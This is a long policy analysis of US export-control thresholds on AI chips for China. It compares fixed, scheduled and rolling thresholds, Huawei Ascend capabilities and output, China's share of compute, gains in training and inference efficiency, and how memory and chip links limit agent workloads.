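BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. That month the new administration told BIS's enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It formally rescinded the rule when it issued the replacement 18 months later. The caps kept rising on paper until 19 November 2026, while companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied.

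Morrison Foerster attributes the retreat to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. CSIS objected that the rule would hurt middle-group countries such as Malaysia and India, and might push them towards Chinese open models. The Commerce Department later called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" (quoted in 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*).

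These complaints are about which countries faced limits and how much paperwork companies had to do, not about limits that rise automatically. Critics who did object to the numbers, as in the CSIS warning, objected that the caps stayed still. The same administration also seems to have kept the foundry schedule, which suggests that moving numbers were not the reason the caps were replaced. But the rule that replaced them has a fixed threshold of 12,000,000 TPP and no schedule.

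### Forecasting errors and measurement errors

Under the Export Control Reform Act, rules should be predictable but flexible enough to adapt. A schedule is better for predictability. A company planning a data centre in January 2025 could look up its cap for early 2027, and raising the cap did not require a summit or lobbying campaign.

A schedule relies on a forecast that may be wrong. If a threshold grows by a factor of *g* a year and the quantity it should track grows by a factor of *a*, the ratio between them changes by a factor of (*a* ÷ *g*)^*t* after *t* years. For the company caps, with *g* at 2.8 and *a* at 3.3, that factor is 1.4 after two years, compared with 11 for a fixed cap. The foundry schedule is a much poorer forecast, but it still helps somewhat. Over four years, laptop chips would outgrow the limit by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.9 if BIS had left it at 30 billion.

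So even a mediocre schedule is usually better than a fixed number if the aim is to keep pace with the technology. Heim questions that aim. When asked in the ChinaTalk discussion whether the chip thresholds would be updated regularly, he said that raising them should depend on the danger. If AI turns out to be fairly harmless over three years, he would raise them, but if progress speeds up, there may be reasons to control more. A schedule raises the threshold in both cases unless someone changes it.

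An index doesn't require a forecast, but someone has to measure it, and small choices about how to do so can change the threshold substantially. Suppose BIS had tied its licensing threshold to the best available chip and kept it at the 2022 ratio of 30%. When AMD launched the MI455X in July 2026, the threshold would have jumped from about 18,000 to 49,000 in a day. If BIS had used 16-bit TPP for the index, the threshold would have risen from 12,000 to 24,000. Chipmakers would also have a new reason to advertise high peak speeds, since each record would raise the threshold and let them sell better chips to China.

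BIS could limit such jumps by averaging the index over a year or two, or by capping each increase. The percentage limits for cloud companies are easier to run because they depend on chip counts a company has to keep anyway, but they only work for companies that BIS trusts to count correctly.

### Bills that would fix thresholds in law

Members of Congress have mostly tried to stop BIS from loosening the thresholds. The GAIN AI Act would have written the TPP threshold of 4,800 into law, but Congress left the Act out of the defence bill it passed in December 2025.

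That month Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would freeze the limits for 30 months. During that time, BIS would have to refuse China any AI chip more advanced than those it could already get. After that, BIS could change its rules if it briefed Congress a month ahead. At the recent doubling times of 1.24 to 1.55 years, the best available chip becomes three to four times as fast in 30 months, so China would fall behind by that factor, a gap the bill's supporters want.

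No such freeze was in force in the autumn of 2026, since Nvidia sold H200s to China under licence in the quarter that ended in October. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

The 1997 computer law, which required reports and a six-month wait, shows how slow threshold changes can become when Congress sets the terms. A six-month wait matters more now because, at present rates, the computing power of the best chip grows 25 to 32% in that time, and that of the largest data centre about 80%. A law could instead schedule increases in the threshold that would take effect unless BIS gave reasons for departing from the schedule.

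## Thresholds tied to the best chips made in China

A rolling technical threshold would follow the best chips made in China instead of the best American ones. It would rise only when Chinese chips improve, so a new generation of Nvidia chips would not loosen the controls.

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed the threshold in a letter from its chairman, John Moolenaar, to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. American companies could sell China chips that are at most a "marginal improvement" on the best chip China makes in commercial quantity. The United States would also limit China's total AI computing power to 10% of the US total. Moolenaar argued that limits based on American chips, such as allowing China to buy nothing better than the fourth-best one, would let Chinese AI develop much faster.

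### How the calculation would work

Each year, intelligence agencies would assess which chips China can make and in what numbers. BIS would then take four measures of the best chip: TPP, performance density, the speed of its links to other chips, and memory bandwidth. If that chip scores *C* on a measure and the permitted margin is *m*, the limit is

*C* × (1 + *m*).

The letter does not give a value for *m* or state how many chips count as a commercial quantity. It also does not specify whether BIS would refuse a chip that exceeds any one limit or, as under the 2022 rule, only a chip that exceeds them all.

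The same limits would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Moolenaar expected those companies to log each job and keep out military users and anyone training the most advanced models.

### Huawei's chips and roadmap

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so the values of *C* come from its Ascend series. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at a Huawei conference, Xu (2025) put the combined speed of 384 Ascend 910Cs at 300,000 trillion operations per second. That is 781 trillion per chip at 16 bits, or a TPP of about 12,500. The table gives TPP for the 910C and its successors. The specifications from the 960DT onwards come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

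| Ascend chip | Release | Highest TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 2025 | 12,500 | 3,200 |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 960DT | early 2027 | 16,000 | 9,600 |
| 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 32,000 (4-bit) | 2,400 |
| 970 | 2028 | 56,000 (4-bit) | 14,400 |
| 980 | 2029 | 112,000 (4-bit) | 38,400 |

The 950DT is the newest chip in use. Its first cluster opened in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The fastest version has a TPP of about 8,750 at 16 bits, slightly higher than the table shows. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has moved the 960 forward from the end of 2027.

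The TPP of Huawei's chips fell by about a third between the 910C and the 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI explains that many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC in Taiwan, while the 950 depends mostly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Large dies are more likely to contain a defect, so Huawei probably shrank them to get more working chips from a less mature process.

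### A worked example

If the 950DT is taken as China's best chip and the margin is 10%, its TPP of 8,000 gives a limit of 8,800, and its memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second gives a limit of 4,400. Its two dies have a density of 10 (8,000 ÷ 800), so the density limit is 11, though it would be lower if BIS also counted the chip's small input and output dies. Huawei advertises a link speed of 2,000 gigabytes per second, which gives a limit of 2,200, far above the link speeds of the Nvidia chips below.

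| | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 8,800 | 11 | 4,400 | |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 6 | 2,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19 | 4,800 | No |

BIS has approved H200 sales to China, but under the rolling threshold the chip would exceed every limit except the one on link speed. Nvidia could comply by disabling 44% of the H200's arithmetic capacity and slightly slowing its memory. The modified chip would still have 3.7 times the H20's TPP.

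The rolling threshold of 8,800 would fall between the two TPP limits now in force. It is almost twice 4,800, the level at which every data-centre chip needs a licence, and less than half of 21,000, the level at which a chip loses case-by-case review. Judged by the chips China makes, the 4,800 limit is clearly out of date, since the 950DT has 1.7 times that TPP and the 910C has 2.6 times. The 21,000 limit is 2.6 times the 950DT's TPP, but the 960PR will exceed that limit in the third quarter of 2027 if Huawei keeps to its roadmap.

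The result depends on which chip the agencies choose. With the 910C, the limits would be 13,750 for TPP and 3,520 for memory bandwidth, which would allow faster arithmetic but exclude the H20. The 910C may not count as a chip China can make by itself, however, because Epoch AI cites a teardown that found TSMC dies and Korean memory in it. If BIS had used the 910C in 2025 and the 950DT in 2026, the TPP limit would have fallen by 36%, and some chips that Nvidia could sell in 2025 would have been illegal to sell in 2026.

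The four measures can also rank chips differently. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, the H20 outperformed the chips China was mass-producing in 2025. The H20 did have 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, but it had less than a fifth of the 910C's TPP.

Specifications also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although it has about 80% of the TPP. An Nvidia chip with 10% more TPP than the 910C would therefore be about 45% faster in practice.

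### Resetting the limit each year

Huawei plans to release a new generation of chips every year and double their computing power each time. At that rate, Chinese chips would use up a 10% margin in log₂ 1.1 = 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. Just before the next yearly reset, the limit would be 55% of the best Chinese chip's TPP.

The 960PR could cause the opposite problem. Its 4-bit speed is four times its 8-bit speed, which doubles its TPP to 32,000. That would raise the limit to 35,200, almost as high as the B200's 36,000, but the 960PR has less than a third of the B200's memory bandwidth. If BIS took the best value of each measure across chips, it could combine the 960PR's TPP with the 960DT's memory and allow an American chip better than either.

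Performance density would rise more slowly than TPP. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin fits 224 million. It expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage through 2030. Huawei therefore must get most of its planned gains from larger dies or more of them, which raise TPP without raising density. When the 960DT matches the H200's TPP, the density limit could still keep the H200 out of China.

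### Is the gap widening?

The gap between American and Chinese chips widened sharply in 2026. It would narrow for a while in 2027 if Huawei delivers the 960DT on time.

| Chips compared | American lead in TPP | American lead in memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| B300 and 910C, 2025 | 4.5× | 2.5× |
| Rubin and 950DT, late 2026 | 17.5× | 4.8× to 5.5× |
| Rubin and 960DT, early 2027 | 8.8× | 2× to 2.3× |

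The jump in 2026 comes partly from Huawei's smaller dies and partly from Rubin's fast low-precision arithmetic. At 16 bits, Rubin has about seven times the TPP of the fastest 950DT. Rubin's highest TPP is 11 times that of the 910C, which Huawei still makes. The lower memory ratios use a bandwidth of 19,200 gigabytes per second for Rubin, and the higher ones use Epoch AI's figure of 22,000.

Over a longer period, Huawei's roadmap suggests slower progress than in the United States. From the 910C to the 970, Huawei's highest TPP would double every 1.7 years, or every three years without the extra 4-bit speed. The TPP of the best American chips has doubled every 1.24 to 1.55 years since 2020.

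Forecasts of the gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips have changed quickly. Epoch AI once judged that Chinese hardware was catching up on paper, but it now expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. It expected no Ascend chip to approach the B200's peak speed before the 970 in late 2028. Under Huawei's newer roadmap, the 960PR would reach 89% of the B200's TPP more than a year earlier, though with much slower memory.

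### How many chips can Huawei make?

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Commerce Department expected 200,000 chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. In December 2025, McGuire used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates the same number.

For 2026, Epoch AI expects 1.5 million chips and works out the total from the memory available for each type:

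| Chip | Number made | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably Chinese, slower than high-bandwidth memory | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggling | 340,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | Three quarters Chinese, the rest smuggled | 160,000 |

The total of 880,000 H100-equivalents is less than 4% of the 23 million Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has much less computing power.

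High-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than processor dies do. SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But the stockpile of foreign memory should run out in 2026. If Huawei then relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI expects it to produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028. By that year, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory should have shrunk from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its chips will be further ahead of Huawei's than they are now.

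Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how this affects a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has 81,000 H100-equivalents, up from 19,000 in June 2025. That is 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Each H100-equivalent at Horinger costs about 2.5 times as much as one at Colossus 2 and needs about 2.5 times as much electricity. Epoch projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, less than 4% of what it expects at Meta's Hyperion. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre, also in China, is larger than Horinger and already had 130,000 H100-equivalents in January.

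Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its Atlas 950 system connects up to 8,192 chips, with 6.5 times the aggregate TPP of a 72-chip Rubin rack. DeepSeek plans a site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 950DTs, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that twice that many 950DTs will be produced in 2026. About 9,100 Rubins would provide the same TPP as 160,000 950DTs.

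### Holding China to 10%

Critics object that limits on single chips don't restrict how many chips are sold. Moolenaar agrees, warning in his letter of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". If Nvidia sold China three million chips with a TPP of 8,800 in a year, they would add 1.7 million H100-equivalents, almost twice Huawei's 2026 output. The 10% cap is meant to prevent this. BIS would add up China's own chips and those sold to it, and refuse licences that would take the total over the cap.

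China may already be over the cap. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%, which puts China at 21% of the American total. Tao also cites RAND, which estimates that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. A tenfold advantage would put China exactly at the cap.

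Applying Epoch AI's shares to the world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 gives the United States 14.1 million and China 3 million. The cap would have been 1.4 million. If the American total grows 2.6-fold a year, the cap rises to 3.7 million at the end of 2026 and 9.6 million a year later. Huawei's 2026 output alone would raise China's total to 3.9 million, above the cap, so BIS would have to refuse all sales. But even if Huawei doubled its output in 2027, China could import almost 4 million H100-equivalents under the cap by the end of that year.

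The cap would therefore keep pace with American data centres without anyone having to raise it. It would not produce the "ever-widening gap" that Moolenaar wants, at least as a ratio, because China could always have a tenth of the American total. The larger difficulty is measuring how much computing power China has. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis believes have reached China would equal about 1.8 million H100-equivalents if they were as efficient as those in Colossus 2. The letter does not mention smuggled chips in its sum, and leaving them out could understate China's total by more than Huawei makes in a year.

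### Would Beijing let companies buy the chips?

Moolenaar argues that selling some chips to China would keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware. They would keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and give Huawei less business. Because the chips would be only slightly better than Huawei's, the United States would lose little of its lead.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 makes this dependence doubtful. The H200 has twice the 950DT's TPP, but in July 2026 Chinese officials were considering limiting purchases to fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Companies had to say how many they wanted and why. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing sometimes required buyers to also purchase Chinese chips, in a 70:30 ratio. The institute expects H200s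 to serve as a "temporary bridge" until China can make enough of its own chips. If Beijing rations a chip twice as fast as Huawei's, it has even less reason to welcome one that is only 10% faster.

McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. China's continued limits after the United States offered the H200 make this less likely, though it could be holding out for a newer chip. Supporters of the rolling threshold would see little harm in a Chinese refusal, since American companies would lose sales but the United States would keep its lead in computing power.

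Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, called it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Bernstein analysts forecast Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, because of both American restrictions and Beijing's support for domestic suppliers.

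### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also argue that controls help Huawei by sending it customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The effect is easiest to see in software, which Epoch AI thinks could improve faster as more developers have to use Huawei's Ascend chips and expose faults that Huawei can fix. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Chinese company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, from Tech Buzz China, examines whether that claim is plausible.

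Extra demand does less to increase production. McGuire notes that China could not make enough 910Cs for its own customers, so losing some buyers to Nvidia would not have left Huawei's factories idle. Separate American controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory limit supply, and the rolling threshold would leave those controls in place. If Chinese chips improved faster anyway, the threshold would rise with them, whereas a fixed one would fall further behind.

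The critics' argument will become stronger if memory stops being scarce. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. With that much capacity, Huawei could fill orders that American controls had prevented Nvidia from filling.

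## Whether a threshold on chips still limits what AI can do

A threshold can limit Chinese companies to weaker or fewer chips without holding back their AI, because developers get more out of the same chips every year. Better methods reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality and to run it. Training efficiency affects who can build a model, while efficiency in use affects how much work a finished model can do on its owner's chips. These two kinds of efficiency improve at very different rates.

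### Training gets more efficient

The clearest measurements come from image recognition. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a study of models that sort the photographs in a standard collection called ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train such a model to 93% accuracy halved every nine months, so better methods alone made training 2.5 times as efficient each year.

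Cheaper hardware adds to the gain. Training a model to the same accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, falling at least 3.8-fold a year. The evidence for language models is thinner. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

Rates for the newest models are harder to establish because the leading developers have stopped publishing how they train them. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

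A buyer with a fixed set of chips benefits from better methods but not from cheaper hardware. If methods improved at the image-recognition rate, training a given model would take a sixteenth of the computing power after three years. The 757 H100s that a data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence could then train a model that takes about 12,000 today.

### Use gets cheaper much faster

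Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In one more extreme case, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

Other estimates vary enormously. Buntz (2025), in *AI's great compression*, reports that Stanford's AI Index found a 280-fold fall over 18 months for comparable performance, or about 43-fold a year. The blog post *How much does it cost to think?* (2026) describes an MIT study that found a fall of only five- to tenfold a year. The estimate also depends heavily on the test used. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the yearly fall was 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

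The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, adjusted for quality. These prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of about 2.1. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models write out long intermediate steps and so use more tokens for each answer. The result is also sensitive to how quality is measured. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the estimate by 0.49 log points a year.

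None of these prices directly measures what a fixed set of chips can do, since they also reflect cheaper hardware and sellers' profits. Computing power per dollar improves 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year. Dividing Epoch AI's 13-fold figure by that improvement leaves about ninefold, while doing the same to Zhu's figure leaves only 1.4-fold. Estimates that separate technical progress from other factors are noisy. When Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues extended their analysis in *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* to three more benchmarks, the results were somewhat similar but much more scattered.

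### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe what efficiency does with a simple model. A developer spends *i* dollars, which buy *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations at current hardware prices. Those operations produce a model with performance

*p* = *f*ₐ(*b*).

The function *f*ₐ represents the quality of training methods, which improves over time. An export threshold reduces *b* by making chips scarce, but does not affect *f*ₐ wherever methods circulate freely.

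Better methods let more developers reach any given level of performance (the access effect) and let each developer get more performance from the computing power it already has (the performance effect).

Suppose an American developer has ten times the computing power of a Chinese one and needs all of it to reach some dangerous capability. Both developers' methods double in efficiency every nine months, and neither adds chips. The table shows each developer's effective computing power as a multiple of what the capability required at the start.

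| Months | American developer | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 27 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 |

The Chinese developer reaches the capability after log₂ 10 × 9 ≈ 30 months, which is the delay caused by the American developer's tenfold advantage in computing power. By then, the American developer can train a model that would have taken ten times as much computing power at the start, so its lead has not shrunk.

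In practice, both developers would add chips. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If the American developer keeps up that rate and the Chinese one grows 2.6-fold a year, the delay shrinks to 15 months, while the American advantage in computing power widens from tenfold to 17-fold. Whether the controls seem to be weakening or working therefore depends on whether one cares about the delay or the advantage in computing power.

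### The case that weaker chips are enough

*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that controls based on hardware thresholds are futile because better software makes up for weaker chips. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent's documentation names the H20, the chip Nvidia designed to fall outside the 2023 thresholds. Hunyuan-Large outscored other open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, on several benchmarks.

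Tencent used several methods to get the most from its chips:

- It built the model as a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which only a few work on each token.
- It did much of the arithmetic in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as at 32 bits.
- It divided the model's parameters among many chips with Microsoft's DeepSpeed software.
- It let chips read each other's memory directly, without going through the CPU.

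Nvidia used only its driver software to block direct data transfers between RTX 4090 gaming cards, and in June 2024 a startup called Tiny Corp released altered drivers that restored them. Anyone can therefore download a driver that removes one of the reasons these cards work poorly together.

The evidence about Hunyuan-Large is weaker than Gupta and colleagues suggest. They checked Tencent's code to see which chips it could run on, but could narrow the list only to recent Nvidia data-centre chips, which include the A100 and H100 as well as the H20, so the claim rests on the documentation. They also put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, although the H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's. Some of their other evidence, such as Tencent's use of A100s for an image model, shows that Chinese companies had controlled chips, which is a different problem from uncontrolled chips being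 good enough.

Hunyuan-Large was also a fairly modest project, taking about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the 10²⁵ that GPT-4 exceeded in 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, with chips working at 40% of peak speed, would need about 32,000 H100s or 217,000 H20s. The threshold makes such a run more expensive but doesn't rule it out, since a company could use H20s if it could buy, power and connect that many.

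### What a relative lead is worth

The main reply to *Whack-a-Chip* is the performance effect: software that improves a weak chip's performance usually helps a strong one too. Google introduced bfloat16 and Microsoft wrote DeepSpeed, so American developers can use the same methods on better chips. Chinese developers have more reason to look for savings, but other developers can use the methods they publish.

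Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that the surviving lead matters most in direct competition, such as trading and litigation, where the side with even a slightly better model can win most of the benefit. Cybersecurity could be similar, if the side with the better model finds and repairs flaws before the other side can exploit them.

A lead in AI matters less where performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and nobody gains much from doing it better. A lead may also matter little where attack is easier than defence. If someone designs a toxin with a protein model, defenders with a much better model may still not find a cure.

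Biology also poses a problem for chip thresholds, because specialised models can take little computing power to train. Pilz, Heim and Brown put the training of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, at only 10²⁰ operations. A single H20 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in about 20 days. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction among the dangers its controls address, but no plausible threshold would stop anyone from training a specialised model of that size.

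### How far Chinese models trail

In late 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. In May, Epoch AI described open models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". Comparisons of released models will understate the American lead if developers hold back their strongest ones.

Chinese chips are much further behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates the gap at around four years. But Chinese developers do not depend on Huawei alone. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and Chinese production that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

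At the growth rates in the example above, a sevenfold gap should produce a delay of about a year. The actual lag seems shorter, perhaps partly because national totals overstate the computing power available to any one American model. Epoch AI thinks the five developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, since companies also use AI chips for other work, such as recommender systems. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad and study published models and methods instead of rediscovering them.

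So the controls have not kept Chinese companies from building strong models, as Gupta and colleagues predicted. But this does not show that chips below the threshold were enough, because nobody outside the companies knows which chips most of them used. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Zhipu AI was the only notable developer whose training documents named Huawei's chips. The others could have used H20s, or stockpiled, smuggled or rented H100s.

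Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that a lack of computing power still limits them. Huawei shelved a worldwide rollout of its AI chips in September because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

The access effect is even stronger for running models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A gaming card that needs no licence can therefore run a model close to the best of a year earlier, no matter who trained it.

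### Memory and links for AI agents

One user running last year's model on a gaming card is a much smaller concern than a data centre running thousands of copies. Much of the work in such data centres now comes from agents, systems in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and testing a program. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that such long tasks dominate inference traffic.

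Agents put a heavy load on memory because each task builds up a long record, which the chip must reread for every new token. Suppose a record reaches 200,000 tokens at 100 kilobytes each, or 20 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most 3,350 ÷ 20 ≈ 168 tokens a second across all its users, regardless of its TPP. The H20, with its faster memory, could produce up to 200.

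Memory capacity also matters. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, too much for a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes, enough to hold the parameters and 97 gigabytes of records.

When a model is too large for one chip, several chips must exchange results for every token, and slow links delay them. Fast links let a designer spread the model over more chips, so each holds fewer parameters and has more room for records. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a B200 produced 941 tokens a second in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack of 72, although the TPP per chip was the same in both.

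Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives a result from Epoch AI's inference index, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. It concerns the GB300, Nvidia's name for the B300 generation in racks of 72:

| Measure | GB300 compared with H100 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× |
| 8-bit speed | 2.5× |
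| TPP | 3.5× |
| Capacity to run agents | about 25× |

Chips of the same generation have only about half as much capacity in groups of eight, so the links account for a factor of 1.9. Larger memory probably explains much of the rest.

BIS's limit on remote access allows 757 H100s or 214 B300s. In fast-linked racks, the B300s could run about seven times as many agents as the H100s. The H100s are still better for 16-bit training, so the same limit has become looser for running agents and stricter for 16-bit training.

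A low TPP may also understate a chip's value for inference. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese chip beat the H200 in some tasks, including ones with long inputs. The maker ran and selected the tests, so they are weak evidence of the chip's general performance.

BIS could add limits on memory bandwidth and links between chips, as it has done at various times, but it would have to define memory carefully. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Groq's chips use no high-bandwidth memory. They keep data on the processor and move it at 150,000 gigabytes per second, so a limit on traffic to separate memory stacks would not cover them.

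Measuring how many tokens a chip produces would avoid some of these gaps, but software and test conditions change the result too much for it to serve as a legal threshold. Wing VC reports that AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens a second with one model in February 2026 and 3,660 in May, after three changes to a free program for running models. The number of simultaneous requests matters even more. In tests that Nexithon Technologies describes, a Rubin system produced about 49,000 tokens a second when it handled 1,536 requests at once and about 800 when it handled five.
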